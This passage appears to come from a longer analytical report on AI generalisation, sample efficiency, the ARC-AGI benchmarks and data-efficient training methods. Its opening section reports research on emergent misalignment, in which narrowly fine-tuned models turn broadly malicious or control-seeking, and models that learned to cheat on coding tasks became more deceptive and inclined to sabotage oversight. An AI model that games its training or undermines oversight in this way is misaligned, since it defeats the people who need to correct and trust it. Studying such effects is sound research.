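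The rate of misalignment after narrow training varies a lot. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), OLMo 3 7B gave misaligned answers more than 40% of the time after training on wrong advice, while over 95% of the original model's answers were aligned. The rate was highest on questions about safety and harm, which are closest to the training data. *Activation Oracles* (2025) fine-tuned two models, with 8 and 9 billion parameters, separately on three kinds of bad advice, but mixed in ordinary chat data. Only one of the six resulting models showed significant misalignment, at 18%.

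The change may also be shallow. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that it depended heavily on superficial features of the training data. A few good examples seemed to repair a misaligned model almost at once, largely because the good and bad answers differed in length. OpenAI's researchers likewise reported that 200 good examples fully suppressed the misalignment from insecure code, and it would be worth checking whether length played a part there too. They also found that more realistic training had less dramatic effects. Models that learned to cheat on real coding tasks became more deceptive and more inclined to sabotage oversight, but not broadly malicious.

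Experiments on emergent misalignment show that it is too simple to say that models generalise poorly. Lampinen and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 3,600 examples about invented celebrities, and it couldn't infer the reverse of a single sentence, but training on a similar number of examples of bad car advice changed what a model said about crime. Emergent misalignment isn't evidence of sample efficiency, since 6,000 examples is a lot. The experiments also didn't include people, so they can't show that models generalise more widely than people do.

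How far a lesson spreads is therefore a separate question from which lesson the model learns. Insecure code fits several lessons, just as the number 16 fits both "powers of two" and "even numbers". The model could learn to write careless Python, to help students recognise security flaws, or to harm its users. The educational version of the dataset had the same faulty code, but a request for teaching material made the harmless lesson more plausible. Which lesson the model learns also depends on its prior. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the reason for the broad spread as still contested, and cites evidence that insecure code tends to produce models that seek control and violate privacy, while incorrect advice produces models that recommend harmful things. A more sample-efficient model would need fewer examples to learn a lesson, but it could still learn the wrong one.

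## Tests on unfamiliar tasks and the record of working systems

People often give AI systems tasks that their developers never prepared them for. The best-known attempt to measure how well systems perform on such tasks is ARC-AGI, a series of three tests. Chollet published the first in 2019, along with a proposal to define intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. The ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded, now runs the series.

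### Puzzles and games without instructions

A task in ARC-AGI-1 or ARC-AGI-2 usually shows two to five pairs of coloured grids. The same unstated rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second, and the test-taker has to work it out and apply it to a new grid. Each task has its own rule, so memorising old answers shouldn't help. The tasks require no language or facts, only basic ideas such as counting, symmetry and the persistence of objects, so a large model gets little benefit from the text it was trained on.

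*ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) describes a puzzle containing a framed rectangle with holes in it. The solver has to crop the grid to the rectangle, resize the coloured objects and fit each one into the hole of the same shape. None of these steps is difficult, but the solver has to infer all three from a few examples and combine them.

The researchers made the second version partly because blind search had worked too well on the first. The programs in a 2020 competition had together solved 49% of the hidden tasks, mostly by trying huge numbers of combinations of simple operations. The researchers tested the new tasks on 407 people. Each task in the final set was solved by at least two people, but people gave the right answer to only 66% of the test grids they attempted. The foundation's claim that people can solve 100% of the tasks therefore means that some people can solve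 each task, not that a typical person would solve them all.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, uses games instead of puzzles. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. One game, tu93, is a sort of maze with guards and moving patrols. Nobody tells players what the keys do, what happens when they meet a guard or what counts as winning, so they have to find out by trying things. Later levels combine the rules of earlier ones. The games test exploration and planning as well as inferring rules, so they resemble an agent's work more than the puzzles do.

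### How ARC-AGI-3 compares actions

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains the scoring. Ten members of the public try each game. For each level, the foundation ranks the people who finished it by the number of actions they took, and uses the middle person's number as the human baseline. An AI system that finishes the level scores

(human actions ÷ system's actions)².

A system that takes 100 actions when the baseline is 10 scores (10/100)², or 1%, and one that takes twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25%. A system can earn a little extra for beating the baseline, which may make up for inefficiency on other levels. Level 1 has a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2 and so on, because people and machines can sometimes pass the early levels by luck.

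Suppose a game has five levels and a system finishes only three of them:

| Level | Human actions | System's actions | Level score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 100% | 1 |
| 2 | 20 | 40 | 25% | 2 |
| 3 | 30 | 60 | 25% | 3 |
| 4 | 40 | not finished | 0% | 4 |
| 5 | 50 | not finished | 0% | 5 |

The score for the game is (1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 0.25) ÷ 15 = 15%, even though the system finished 60% of the levels. The final score is the average over all games.

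This measure is closer to sample efficiency than most test scores, because it counts how much experience a system needs in a new environment. It counts only moves in the game, so a system can think for any length of time between them. The weights don't change during play, so the measure concerns in-context learning.

The formula also makes low scores look worse than they are. The 25 public games have 183 levels according to *Schema* (2026), or about seven each, and in a seven-level game the first level is worth only 1/28 of the total. A system that finished only the first level of every such game, using 2.7 times as many actions as humans, would score about 0.5%, which was the best score when the benchmark was released.

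The baseline leaves out people who failed to finish the level, and the foundation accepted a game if as few as two of its ten testers completed it. A system that matches the baseline throughout is therefore doing better than a typical member of the public.

### From 3% to 100%

Between 2020 and early 2024, developers scaled up language models more than 10,000-fold, but the best score on ARC-AGI-1 rose only from 20% to about 34%. In late 2024, a preview of OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers, scored 76% at an estimated cost of $200 per task and 88% at $20,000. Scaling up models had raised scores much less than letting a model reason at length about each new task.

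The same thing didn't happen immediately on ARC-AGI-2. In May 2025 the released version of o3 scored 53.0% on ARC-AGI-1 and 3.0% on ARC-AGI-2, where Chollet and colleagues regard any score under 5% as noise. The table shows scores from then on, mostly from ARC Prize's *Results*.

| Date | Model | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | o3 | 3.0% | |
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | | 0.50% |
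| 9 July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.5% | 7.78% |
| 24 July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% | 30.16% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 95.0% | 62.7% or 99.9% |
| 13 October 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | 91.3% | 97.46% |
| 9 November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.8% | 97.72% |
| 10 November 2026 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 94.2% | 99.09% |
| 17 November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 95.8% | 100.00% |

(The 0.50% comes from the foundation's revised scoring in April.)

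GPT-6 Astra has two scores because ARC Prize tested it with two harnesses. A harness is the software around a model that determines which tools the model can use and what it remembers between requests, as The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains. With the Standard harness, the model keeps any notes it chooses to write but loses the rest of its earlier reasoning. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI built for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations to fit in the input.

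Astra scored far higher with the Provider Adapter than with the Standard harness, although the weights were the same. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports Astra's scores at six levels of reasoning effort. They range from 17.5% to 62.7% with the Standard harness and from 96.7% to 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. Even with reasoning effort set to "none", the model solved nearly everything when the adapter let it keep its earlier work.

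OpenAI had already complained about this in July, when GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels when its reasoning was retained and its long conversations were condensed. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet replied that a harness made for the benchmark is not allowed, but general settings that every customer can use are fair.

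That seems right for measuring how well a system learns. A person playing a new game doesn't forget her reasoning after every move, and the extra settings contain no information about the games. But the Standard score is better for comparing companies, because every model is tested through the same interface. ARC Prize now reports both. Its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* mixes results from the two harnesses, and the list of results doesn't show which one produced each score, so the rise from 62.7% in September to 97% or more in October can't be taken as a month's progress.

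With the Provider Adapter and the highest reasoning effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize found that leading models, once they have worked out the rules, usually play about as efficiently as people. It had expected people to keep needing fewer actions even after machines could finish the games.

Astra's 62.7% score was expensive, at $26,098 for 55 games, or about $475 a game. Its 99.9% score cost about $342 a game. Human testers received about $13 for each game attempted, plus $5 for each completed. But few uses of AI depend on beating people at puzzle games cheaply, and the premise is about experience rather than money.

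### Better learning, more practice or better sight

High scores on tests of unfamiliar tasks are evidence of good learning only if the tasks were unfamiliar to the model. A company can have a model invent new puzzles in the ARC style, solve them, check the answers automatically and train on the reasoning that worked. After millions of such puzzles, a puzzle in the hidden test set may resemble one the model has already practised. The ARC Prize Foundation believes this has happened with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, whether or not the companies intended it.

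Its main evidence comes from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. ARC tasks represent colours by numbers, and while solving one of them the model wrote that 3 was green and 6 was magenta. These are the correct colours, but the prompt gave only the numbers and didn't mention ARC. This shows that the model had seen ARC material, but not how much it had practised. ARC puzzles and discussions of them have been online for years, so the model could have learned the code in ordinary pretraining.

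Practice can raise scores. The winners of the foundation's 2025 competition got 24% on ARC-AGI-2 with a model of only 4 billion parameters. They trained it on synthetic puzzles and then on each test puzzle's examples. Scores from this autumn suggest that skill at the puzzles can be narrow. Inkling 2 Small, from the company Thinking Machines, got 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 and 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 got 83.9% and 72.44%. If ARC-AGI-2 mainly measured a general ability to learn new tasks, two models with nearly equal scores on it should not differ almost thirtyfold on the ARC-AGI-3 games. Some of the difference could come from the harness or from weak memory over long games.

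Better perception is another possible explanation. Language models usually receive a grid as a string of symbols, so the cells of a vertical line end up far apart in the string. *ARC Is a Vision Problem!* (Hu, Cy and colleagues, 2025) treated the grids as images. A network of only 18 million parameters, trained on ARC data alone, scored 54.5% on ARC-AGI-1, and a combination of several such networks scored 60.4%, which equals the reported human average. A model can therefore do well on ARC-AGI-1 without language or knowledge of the world, and some of the language models' earlier trouble probably came from difficulty reading the grids.

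However, the network also trained on about 400,000 examples, drawn from 400 puzzles with about 1,000 extra examples of each. Then, for each new puzzle, Hu and colleagues fine-tuned it for about 70 seconds on the two to four examples provided, along with flipped, rotated and recoloured copies. The network therefore learned in its weights from a handful of examples, which fine-tuned language models usually do badly. This worked because it already had suitable assumptions about images and had trained on many puzzles of the same type.

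The early failures on ARC-AGI-3 evidently came from a lack of strategy rather than poor perception. Researchers at Duke University built a harness with a few of the public games in mind. In a variant of one game, it raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1%, even though the model still received the frames in the same format. In another game, the model scored 0.0% with and without the harness, so the strategy that people had built for some games didn't carry over to others.

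The foundation took more care to make ARC-AGI-3 resistant to practice. It scored Astra on 55 private games, which are harder than the public ones and deliberately different from them. To check for novelty, the designers considered two games too similar if one program could solve both while being at least 50% shorter than two separate programs.

Astra's behaviour also looks like learning. It wrote down the rules of each game in a compact notation of its own and updated its plans as it played. In tu93, where ARC Prize let it write and run code, it first wrote a program to find its way through the maze. It then added one for combat and another to predict the patrols, and checked the predictions against what happened. Keeping its reasoning from one move to the next also mattered much more than it should have if Astra had been recalling solutions.

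None of this rules out practice on similar games. OpenAI was clearly following the benchmark by July, and outsiders don't know what it trained Astra on. There is also a small risk that the test games leaked, because the foundation has to send them to each company's servers to test its models. The foundation shares another 55 games with very few partners, and a high score on those would be more convincing.

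But a system that has practised on similar games can still be learning the new one. A person who had played a thousand puzzle games would learn the next one faster, and nobody would call that cheating. Training on many games can supply a prior that makes a new game easy to learn, much as EMPA's designers supplied one by hand. How widely the prior applies matters much more than whether it came from practice. If Astra's skill extends only to small grid games, the premise remains true of most other things an agent might do.

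The history of the series can support either view. Each new version has sent scores back almost to zero. The released o3 fell from 53% to 3%, and GPT-5.6 Sol from 92.5% to 7.8%, though the harness caused part of the second fall. A learner that generalised as well as people do shouldn't collapse when the format changes. But scores have recovered faster each time. Models took about five years to reach nearly 90% on the first version, less than 15 months on the second and about six months on the third. Developers may be getting quicker at targeting new tests, or each generation of models may have less left to learn.

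Action counts also have limits. *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026) points out that a person and a model may solve a task equally efficiently without having learned the same concepts. ARC Prize acknowledges that its games have fixed rules and clear goals and involve no chance. On the current evidence, from 55 hidden games and a median human baseline, it is no longer reasonable to say that leading models need far more experience than people whenever they learn a new environment. But the models forget each game when it leaves their input, so the result tells us little about lasting learning from experience.

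### Games that people buy

Julian Togelius, a computer scientist at New York University, and his colleagues reached a much more pessimistic conclusion in a paper that came out no later than early April 2026, before any of the high scores on ARC-AGI-3. According to Popular Science's *Humans can still beat AI at video games*, they wrote that when a language model faces an unseen game, "the result is almost certain failure."

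The university's summary, *Why AI Still Can't Beat a New Video Game*, gives the reasons. Programs trained by reinforcement learning master one game but may fail if its colours change. Planning programs are more general but need a fast and accurate simulator, which most modern games don't provide. Language models are trained on a lot of text but few sequences of game states and actions, and their well-known successes usually depend on software that people wrote for the particular game.

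Togelius also co-wrote *GVGAI-LLM* (2025), which tested GPT-4o-mini, a small and now very old model, on 540 levels of 118 simple games. The model failed most of them. In an interview for NYU's *Why Are Large Language Models so Terrible at Video Games?*, Togelius said of the other models as well, "They absolutely suck. All of them."

Astra's results contradict the paper's claim, taken as a general statement about unseen games. A language model has now completed nearly all of 55 hidden games, in fewer moves than the median person who finished them and without game-specific software. The results came only about five months after the press coverage, so the claim may well have been accurate for the models its writers knew.

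But Togelius and his colleagues also proposed a harder test, which Astra hasn't passed. A system would have to win the top 100 games on Steam or the iOS App Store, with no earlier training on them, in about as much playing time as a person needs. Such games can take tens of hours, many run in real time, and some have no obvious way to win. In ARC-AGI-3, by contrast, the games are turn-based, and human testers typically spent about eight minutes on a successful attempt. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol has beaten Pokémon FireRed, which is much longer, but detailed guides to that game are available online. A fair test would use commercial games released after a model's training ended.

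### What happens at work

Sutskever's case for the premise comes mostly from working systems. In his interview with Patel, he described asking a model to fix a bug in a program. The model fixes it but introduces a second bug. When the user points this out, the model brings back the first, and the user can go back and forth between the two indefinitely.

This example is striking because the conversation normally still contains both bugs, so the model has the information it needs and fails to use it. But it is weak evidence, because Sutskever gave no figure for how often it happened and was speaking in November 2025, several generations of models ago. People also reintroduce old bugs, though usually not one they have just fixed.

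He wanted to explain why models that did so well on difficult tests had so little effect on the economy. He suggested that reinforcement learning might make models too narrowly focused, but gave more attention to the possibility that companies choose training tasks that resemble the published tests, because they want good scores when they release a model. If models also generalise poorly, high scores won't carry over to ordinary work.

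To illustrate this, Sutskever compared two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours, works through every problem and memorises every technique. The other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career, and he thinks models are like the first, only more so. The comparison explains how a system can be excellent at contests and mediocre at related work, but it doesn't show that real models are like this, since he assumed it in telling the story.

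It does predict that a model's test scores will overstate its usefulness. Some informal evidence supports this. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #197*, judged GPT-6.2 Astra to be more intelligent but less useful in many ways, and said he was still mostly using Claude Opus 5.5. GPT-6.2 has the highest scores on all three ARC-AGI tests (tied on the first). This is one experienced user's preference, not a measurement, and a model can be unhelpful for reasons unrelated to generalisation, such as its manner or how well it follows instructions.

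Sutskever also argued that the human advantage comes from a better learning method rather than just a complicated prior. Evolution may have given people excellent priors for seeing and moving, because their ancestors needed these abilities for hundreds of millions of years. But it can't have prepared them specifically for mathematics or programming, and people learn both reliably from little data. Like the argument from the size of the genome, this doesn't rule out a very general prior, such as a tendency to look for objects, causes and rules that can be combined. Such a prior would help with programming as well as hunting.

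In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel notes that companies buy examples from hundreds of experts for each skill they want to add to a model. That would be a strange expense if models could learn a profession from a few good examples. He concludes that recent progress has come mainly from training on a wider range of material, and that it isn't clear whether models have become much better at learning from it.

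He supports this with an estimate by Epoch AI, a research organisation, that open models are only four months behind the best closed ones. A rival can copy much of a company's data by collecting answers from its public service, but it can't see the company's training techniques. Patel argues that rivals would be further behind if techniques were driving progress. The short lag is some evidence for his view, but techniques also spread when researchers publish papers or change jobs. ARC-AGI-3 may test his argument. An open model from DeepSeek scored only 5.81% in October, a month and a half after Astra's result. If open models get close to 100% early in 2027, that will fit the four-month lag.

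Astra's success on the hidden games seems hard to reconcile with Patel's evidence, since nobody could hire experts to demonstrate games they had never seen. One explanation is that games give clearer feedback than professional work. A player can see what each move does and when a level is over, but someone writing a securities filing can't find out whether a lawyer would approve of it by experimenting with the document. Much of the expert data may serve to show models what good work looks like. If so, the spending on it is good evidence that professional standards are expensive to teach, but weaker evidence that models are slow to learn from what they can observe.

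### Open problems and unpublished research

Research is a useful test of working systems because nobody has the answers in advance. In September 2026, Epoch AI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra on 68 open problems from the collection left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The model solved two within a fixed budget.

Two solutions are hard to explain as memorisation, unless the answers were already in the literature and nobody had noticed. They count against the idea that models can only repeat what experts have shown them. But models have had an enormous amount of practice in mathematics, training programs can often check the answers, and a new proof can come from an unusual combination of familiar methods. Sutskever's first student might therefore also have solved these problems.

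The 66 failures are even weaker evidence about the premise. Mathematicians hadn't solved these problems either, and a human expert with a comparable budget might well have solved none. Without a human result for comparison, a 3% success rate shows only that the system is far from solving such problems on demand. The test also doesn't measure how much data Astra needed to become this good at mathematics, which is what the claim about sample efficiency concerns.

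In a July 2026 study, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on a broader type of research. They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished AI research papers, so the agents couldn't have learned the answers in training. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Repeating one case with GPT-5.6 Sol gave a similar outcome.

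This fits Sutskever's description of systems with excellent technique and poor judgement. Engineering provides frequent feedback because a program either runs or fails, while feedback on whether a result is interesting or convincing comes late and from people. But two cases are too few to give a failure rate, and researchers who have already answered a question in their own way may be hard to please. The agents also had to choose experiments and interpret the results, and failing at either could reflect a lack of research experience rather than slow learning. A more direct test would be to tell the agents why the researchers rejected their work and see how much better they did on the next question.

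## Experiments with methods that learn from less data

AI companies have had little reason to train models to learn as much as possible from each page of text, but that is changing. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha et al., 2025) reports that the computing power used for pretraining grows about fourfold a year, while the amount of text on the web grows by about 3%. Several groups have tested methods that use extra computation to learn more from each observation, and their results give some idea of how long the limits of current systems will last.

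### Learned world models

Standard reinforcement learning wastes most of what an agent observes, but an agent with a world model also learns to predict what it will observe next. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *EfficientZero V2*, describe a program of that name, which plays Atari games as follows:

1. One network compresses the current screen into a list of numbers, called the state.
2. A second network takes the state and a possible action, and predicts the next state and the reward. Training compares its prediction with what happened in the game.
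3. Before each move, the program picks up to eight possible actions and uses the second network to imagine what would follow. It runs 16 of these simulations and concentrates them on the actions that look best.
4. The program then trains itself to choose the actions that the search favoured.

The program also re-evaluates old experience with its latest world model. The points recorded early in training were scored by a much worse player, so they understate how many a good player could get from the same position. A new search gives a better estimate. When the researchers used a conventional estimate instead, the score fell from 61,810 to 26,023 on Asterix and from 16,058 to 9,463 on Q*bert.

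The test allowed 100,000 actions in each of 26 games, or about two hours of play. If random play counts as 0% and the human score as 100%, EfficientZero V2 averaged 243%. Breakout, Demon Attack and Asterix supplied about half of that average. The median was 129%, and the program beat the human score on 15 of the 26 games. It started from scratch, without what human players already know about keys and ladders. By contrast, the agent that Dubey and colleagues tested needed about 4 million inputs to finish one small game.

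MuZero, which also plans with a learned model, averaged only 56% with the same amount of play. The first EfficientZero averaged 195%, and Wang and colleagues attribute its success to training the model on the game's own observations. BBF also scored highly from little play, but without a world model. It has a larger network and trains more on each observation, and it averaged 225%, though its median was 92%.

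EfficientZero V2 also takes little computing to train. For a simulated walking task, 100,000 training steps took 2.7 hours on a server with eight consumer graphics cards. Byrnes counts imagined practice when comparing machines with people, so he would say that the two hours of play understate the program's experience. The program searches through 16 imagined states before every move, and searches again each time it re-evaluates an old one.

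On some games it learned almost nothing. In Private Eye it scored 99.8, compared with 24.9 for random play and 69,571 for people. In Freeway it scored zero. The LessWrong post that disputes the premise notes that most of the bad results come from games with rare rewards, large mazes or long waits. A search that looks a few moves ahead can't find a reward that is hundreds of moves away, and until the program has found one, its world model can't usefully predict where rewards are. A commenter on the post adds that people plan in larger units than single actions, for example by deciding to fetch a key without first imagining every step of the walk.

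Another program, Agent57, beat the standard human score on all 57 Atari games with the help of built-in rewards for novelty. It needed far more than two hours of play, however, so its scores are not evidence that a machine can learn these games quickly.

### Learning Minecraft from recordings

A robot that learns by trial and error can break things while it is still bad at its task. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap therefore tried to train an agent, Dreamer 4, without letting it act in the real environment (*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, 2025). They used Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and make tools in a large three-dimensional world.

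The researchers first trained a world model on 2,541 hours of recorded human play to generate the next video frame from the previous frames and the player's action. They then trained it further to imitate the players on 20 tasks and to predict when a task had succeeded. Finally, the agent practised inside the world model. It started from a recorded moment and chose actions, and the world model generated the consequences. Reinforcement learning favoured actions that led to higher predicted rewards. The agent played the real game only when it was tested.

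In 1,000 test games of an hour each, Dreamer 4 made a stone pickaxe more than 90% of the time and an iron pickaxe 29% of the time. It found a diamond in 0.7% of games. Experienced human players take about 20 minutes on average to find one. The researchers also gave the agent some help with planning by telling it which intermediate task to attempt next.

Hafner and colleagues say Dreamer 4 used 100 times less data than VPT, an earlier OpenAI agent that learned from 270,000 hours of web video and rarely got further than making sticks. This comparison overstates what the world model contributed, because a simple imitation program trained only on the smaller dataset also beat VPT. That may be because the dataset recorded the players' actual key presses, while VPT had to learn from guesses about them. A fairer comparison is with an imitation agent that was built on Gemma 3, a pretrained model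 that understands text and images, and learned from the same recordings. It made an iron pickaxe in 11% of games, and Dreamer 4 made one almost three times as often.

The 2,541 hours are more experience than Dreamer 4's predecessor needed to find diamonds. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) reports that the predecessor found them within 100 million steps in the game, or about 1,400 hours, without human recordings, though its controls were easier because it could make tools with a single command. Dreamer 4's main advance was learning without risky practice, which took considerable computation. The model had 2 billion parameters and trained on 256 to 1,024 of Google's specialised chips.

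One result suggests that later versions could need much less of the expensive data, which is video with a record of the player's actions. When the researchers supplied key presses and mouse movements for only 100 of the 2,541 hours, the world model still got at least 85% of the improvement in accuracy that the full set provided. It also learned to predict the effects of actions in two parts of the game for which it had video but no record of what the players pressed. An agent might therefore learn most of what it needs from ordinary internet video. But the world model's memory covered less than ten seconds of play, and it sometimes failed to track what the player was carrying, which are serious defects in a simulator for long tasks.

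World models are already used outside games. According to the LessWrong post, Waymo and Tesla train their driving systems inside learned simulators, so a lack of world models can't explain why those systems need so much data. The post attributes this to the limited memory in the car. Tesla's current computer has 16 GB, enough for at most about 32 billion parameters at 4 bits each.

Language-model developers mostly train agents in real software environments, because running a program usually takes less compute and is more accurate than predicting its output with a world model. This approach doesn't help an agent learn to negotiate a contract or run a laboratory, because every real attempt takes days. A world model could help a lot with such tasks, but nobody has yet demonstrated one that is general and accurate enough.

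### Getting more from the same text

The simplest way to get more from a small corpus is to train on it several times. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* found that up to four passes are almost as good as the same amount of new text, after which the benefit falls off quickly. Kim and colleagues trained models on only 200 million tokens (about the number of words a person encounters in childhood, by Patel's estimate), and after enough passes the models began to memorise the text and got worse at predicting new text. Making the model bigger caused the same problem, and one with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

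Kim and colleagues found two remedies. The first is weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, so a weight stays large only if the data keep reinforcing it. This discourages the model from memorising accidental details. The best setting for the larger models was about 30 times the usual one, and with it, bigger models always performed better. The second is to train several models on the same text, each with a different random starting point and order of examples, and average their predictions. Each model seems to learn somewhat different patterns.

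The researchers then worked out how much more text an ordinary training method would need to do as well. That method already used the best number of repetitions.

| Method | Data saving, measured | Data saving, extrapolated to unlimited computation |
|---|---|---|
| One model with strong weight decay | 2.09-fold | 2.29-fold |
| Several models, averaged | 3.75-fold | 5.17-fold |

The measured saving of 3.75 came from five models with 1.4 billion parameters each. With the 16 passes that the researchers' tuning rule implies, training them took roughly

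6 × 1.4 billion × 200 million × 16 × 5 ≈ 1.3 × 10²⁰ operations.

A developer who followed the usual advice of 20 tokens per parameter would make one pass over the data with a model of 10 million parameters, which takes about 1.2 × 10¹⁶ operations. The data-saving method therefore uses around 10,000 times as much computation. Applied to 15 trillion tokens, the same proportions would require five models of about 100 trillion parameters each, or 20 times Patel's estimate for today's leading models. Developers could afford this for a small, valuable dataset but not for the whole internet. The final model can still be cheap to run. A single small model trained on the original text and on text written by eight models of the same size kept 83% of the benefit.

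Kim and colleagues also tried the approach on a practical problem, teaching mathematics to a pretrained model, Llama 3.2 3B. They trained eight copies on 4 billion tokens and combined their predictions, which scored 40.6% on average across three tests. One copy trained in the standard way on 73 billion tokens scored 39.2%. They call this a 17.5-fold saving in data, but much of it came from better settings. With the standard settings and 4 billion tokens, the model scored 30.6%, and updating its weights more often raised this to 34.5%. The model trained on 73 billion tokens didn't get this change and might well have benefited from it.

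Another approach is to have a model write new documents based on existing ones. *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining* (Yang and colleagues, 2025) does this without help from a stronger model, according to the LessWrong post. The method first finds pairs of documents in the corpus on similar subjects. It then trains a model to write the second document of each pair from the first, and so to infer what the two have in common. This model writes new documents from the whole corpus, which developers mix into the pretraining data. For example, given an article about a bread recipe, the model might write a beginner's guide to baking.

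The researchers tested this with models of 3 billion and 6 billion parameters and up to a trillion tokens of training. The models did better than ones trained on the same number of tokens of repeated text. They achieved up to about 60% of the improvement on question-answering tests that 20 times as much original text would have brought. If every doubling of the text helped equally, this would be equivalent to having 20^0.6 ≈ 6 times as much original text. The true figure is probably lower, because repeating text a few times is nearly as good as using new text, so the last doublings would add little. The method also needs extra computation to match the documents, train the model that writes the new text, and generate that text.

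All the facts in the new documents were already in the corpus or in the separate model that matched the documents. The new documents help because ordinary pretraining treats each document separately, and so makes little use of the connections between them. People constantly make such connections, as the best learners of the chess ranking did.

### Practice on abstract patterns

If people learn quickly because they have a good prior, a model might get part of one from something other than language. Lee and colleagues (2026) tried this with cellular automata, which are grids of cells that all change together, with one rule determining each cell's next value from the values of its neighbours. The researchers used small random neural networks as rules, ran each one, and discarded the patterns that were too simple or too chaotic. Before showing a language model any text, they trained it to predict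 how the grids would continue. Every sequence had its own rule, so the model could succeed only by working out the rule from the earlier grids.

The researchers reported that 164 million tokens of these patterns reduced a language model's later perplexity (a measure of its uncertainty about the next token) by 5.7%. This is surprising because the patterns contain no words or facts.

Most of the benefit may have come from correcting a poor starting point. In *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*, Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026) repeated one of the experiments with a 400-million-parameter model and got a 5.4% improvement. They then reduced the size of the random numbers that represent each token at the start of training. This change alone improved the model without automaton practice by 9.0%, and adding the practice then made no difference.

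In further experiments, practice on automata did help when the model had only 50 or 100 million tokens of text, even with good settings, but the benefit was gone by 1 billion tokens. The smaller amounts are close to what a child hears, so this is modest evidence that an abstract prior can help a learner who gets little language. But when Stern and colleagues gave every method the same total computing power, models trained only on text predicted new text at least as well as models that also practised on automata, even if the text-only models had to repeat the same 100 million tokens.

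The experiment is also a reason to be cautious about other reported gains in sample efficiency. Researchers usually put more effort into tuning a new method than into tuning the baseline, and an apparent gain can disappear once someone improves the baseline.

### Learning without forgetting

Current systems also have trouble with continual learning. Each training step adjusts the weights to fit the current batch of data, and nothing in the calculation preserves the older skills stored in those same weights. A model trained only on new material therefore tends to get worse at what it learned before.

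Stern and colleagues measured forgetting with automata, nested brackets and computer code. In each case, a model spent the first 5% of its training on this material and the rest on ordinary text, and it began to forget the material as soon as the text started. This happened even with code, which shares most of its tokens with ordinary text, so the cause wasn't just that the model had learned not to predict symbols that no longer appeared. Forgetting also occurs in larger experiments and with natural data. Stern and colleagues cite a study in which training on German made a model worse at English, although it had already trained on 300 billion tokens of English.

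When the researchers put the same material into 5% of every batch throughout training, the models kept the skill and continued to improve at it, with no increase in total computation. A company that still has its old training data can therefore prevent most of the damage by mixing enough of that data with the new. This is much less convenient for an agent that is supposed to learn from each day's work by the next day, because it would have to train again on a sample of everything else it knows each time.

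The remedy preserves old skills, but it doesn't help the model learn a new fact from one mention. The LessWrong post suggests that lasting learning on the job will require a world model, a way to compress the context into the weights, and far more computation per interaction than current systems use.

In March 2026, the cognitive scientist Emmanuel Dupoux and the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Jitendra Malik argued that deployed systems don't learn in this sense. According to The Indian Express' *Why AI systems don't learn on their own*, they said people have to collect new data and retrain a system whenever conditions change. None of the experiments described here tested a deployed frontier system, so they don't show whether any company has since released one that learns this way. A product that only saves notes about its users wouldn't count, because that is learning in context.

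Dupoux, LeCun and Malik proposed a design with three parts. System A learns by observing, as a language model does in pretraining. System B learns by acting, as in reinforcement learning. System M controls what the agent focuses on, when it explores, and which of the other two systems should be learning. Engineers currently make most of these choices. A working System M might have helped the models that kept repeating one recipe in the potion-brewing game.

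The three researchers suggest evolving System M over millions of simulated lifetimes rather than designing it by hand, with selection for agents that learn quickly in varied and unpredictable surroundings. Each agent might then need little data, but the search that produced it, like human evolution, would need an enormous amount of experience. It would also need simulators that run faster than real time and include realistic physics and social behaviour. No results yet show that the proposal works.

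### How far the savings go

Leading open models train on at least 70,000 times as many tokens as the number of words a person encounters in childhood. Suppose that four passes over the text save a factor of 4, that averaging many heavily regularised models saves 5, and that synthetic documents save 6. If the savings simply multiplied, they would come to

4 × 5 × 6 = 120,

which would leave a gap of about 600. This is optimistic in several ways. It uses the extrapolated figure for averaging and the generous one for synthetic documents, and leading developers may already repeat their best data or train on synthetic text. On the other hand, the size of a corpus is only an upper limit on the data a model needs, so the gap that matters could be much smaller than 70,000.

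Some methods work better together. Kim and colleagues gained more from combining strong weight decay, larger models and averaging than from using any one of them alone. Other methods, such as automaton practice and better starting weights, overlap because they fix the same weakness. Averaging and synthetic documents might also overlap, since a model that trains on another model's text gets some of the benefit of averaging the two models. Nobody has tested all these methods together at a large scale.

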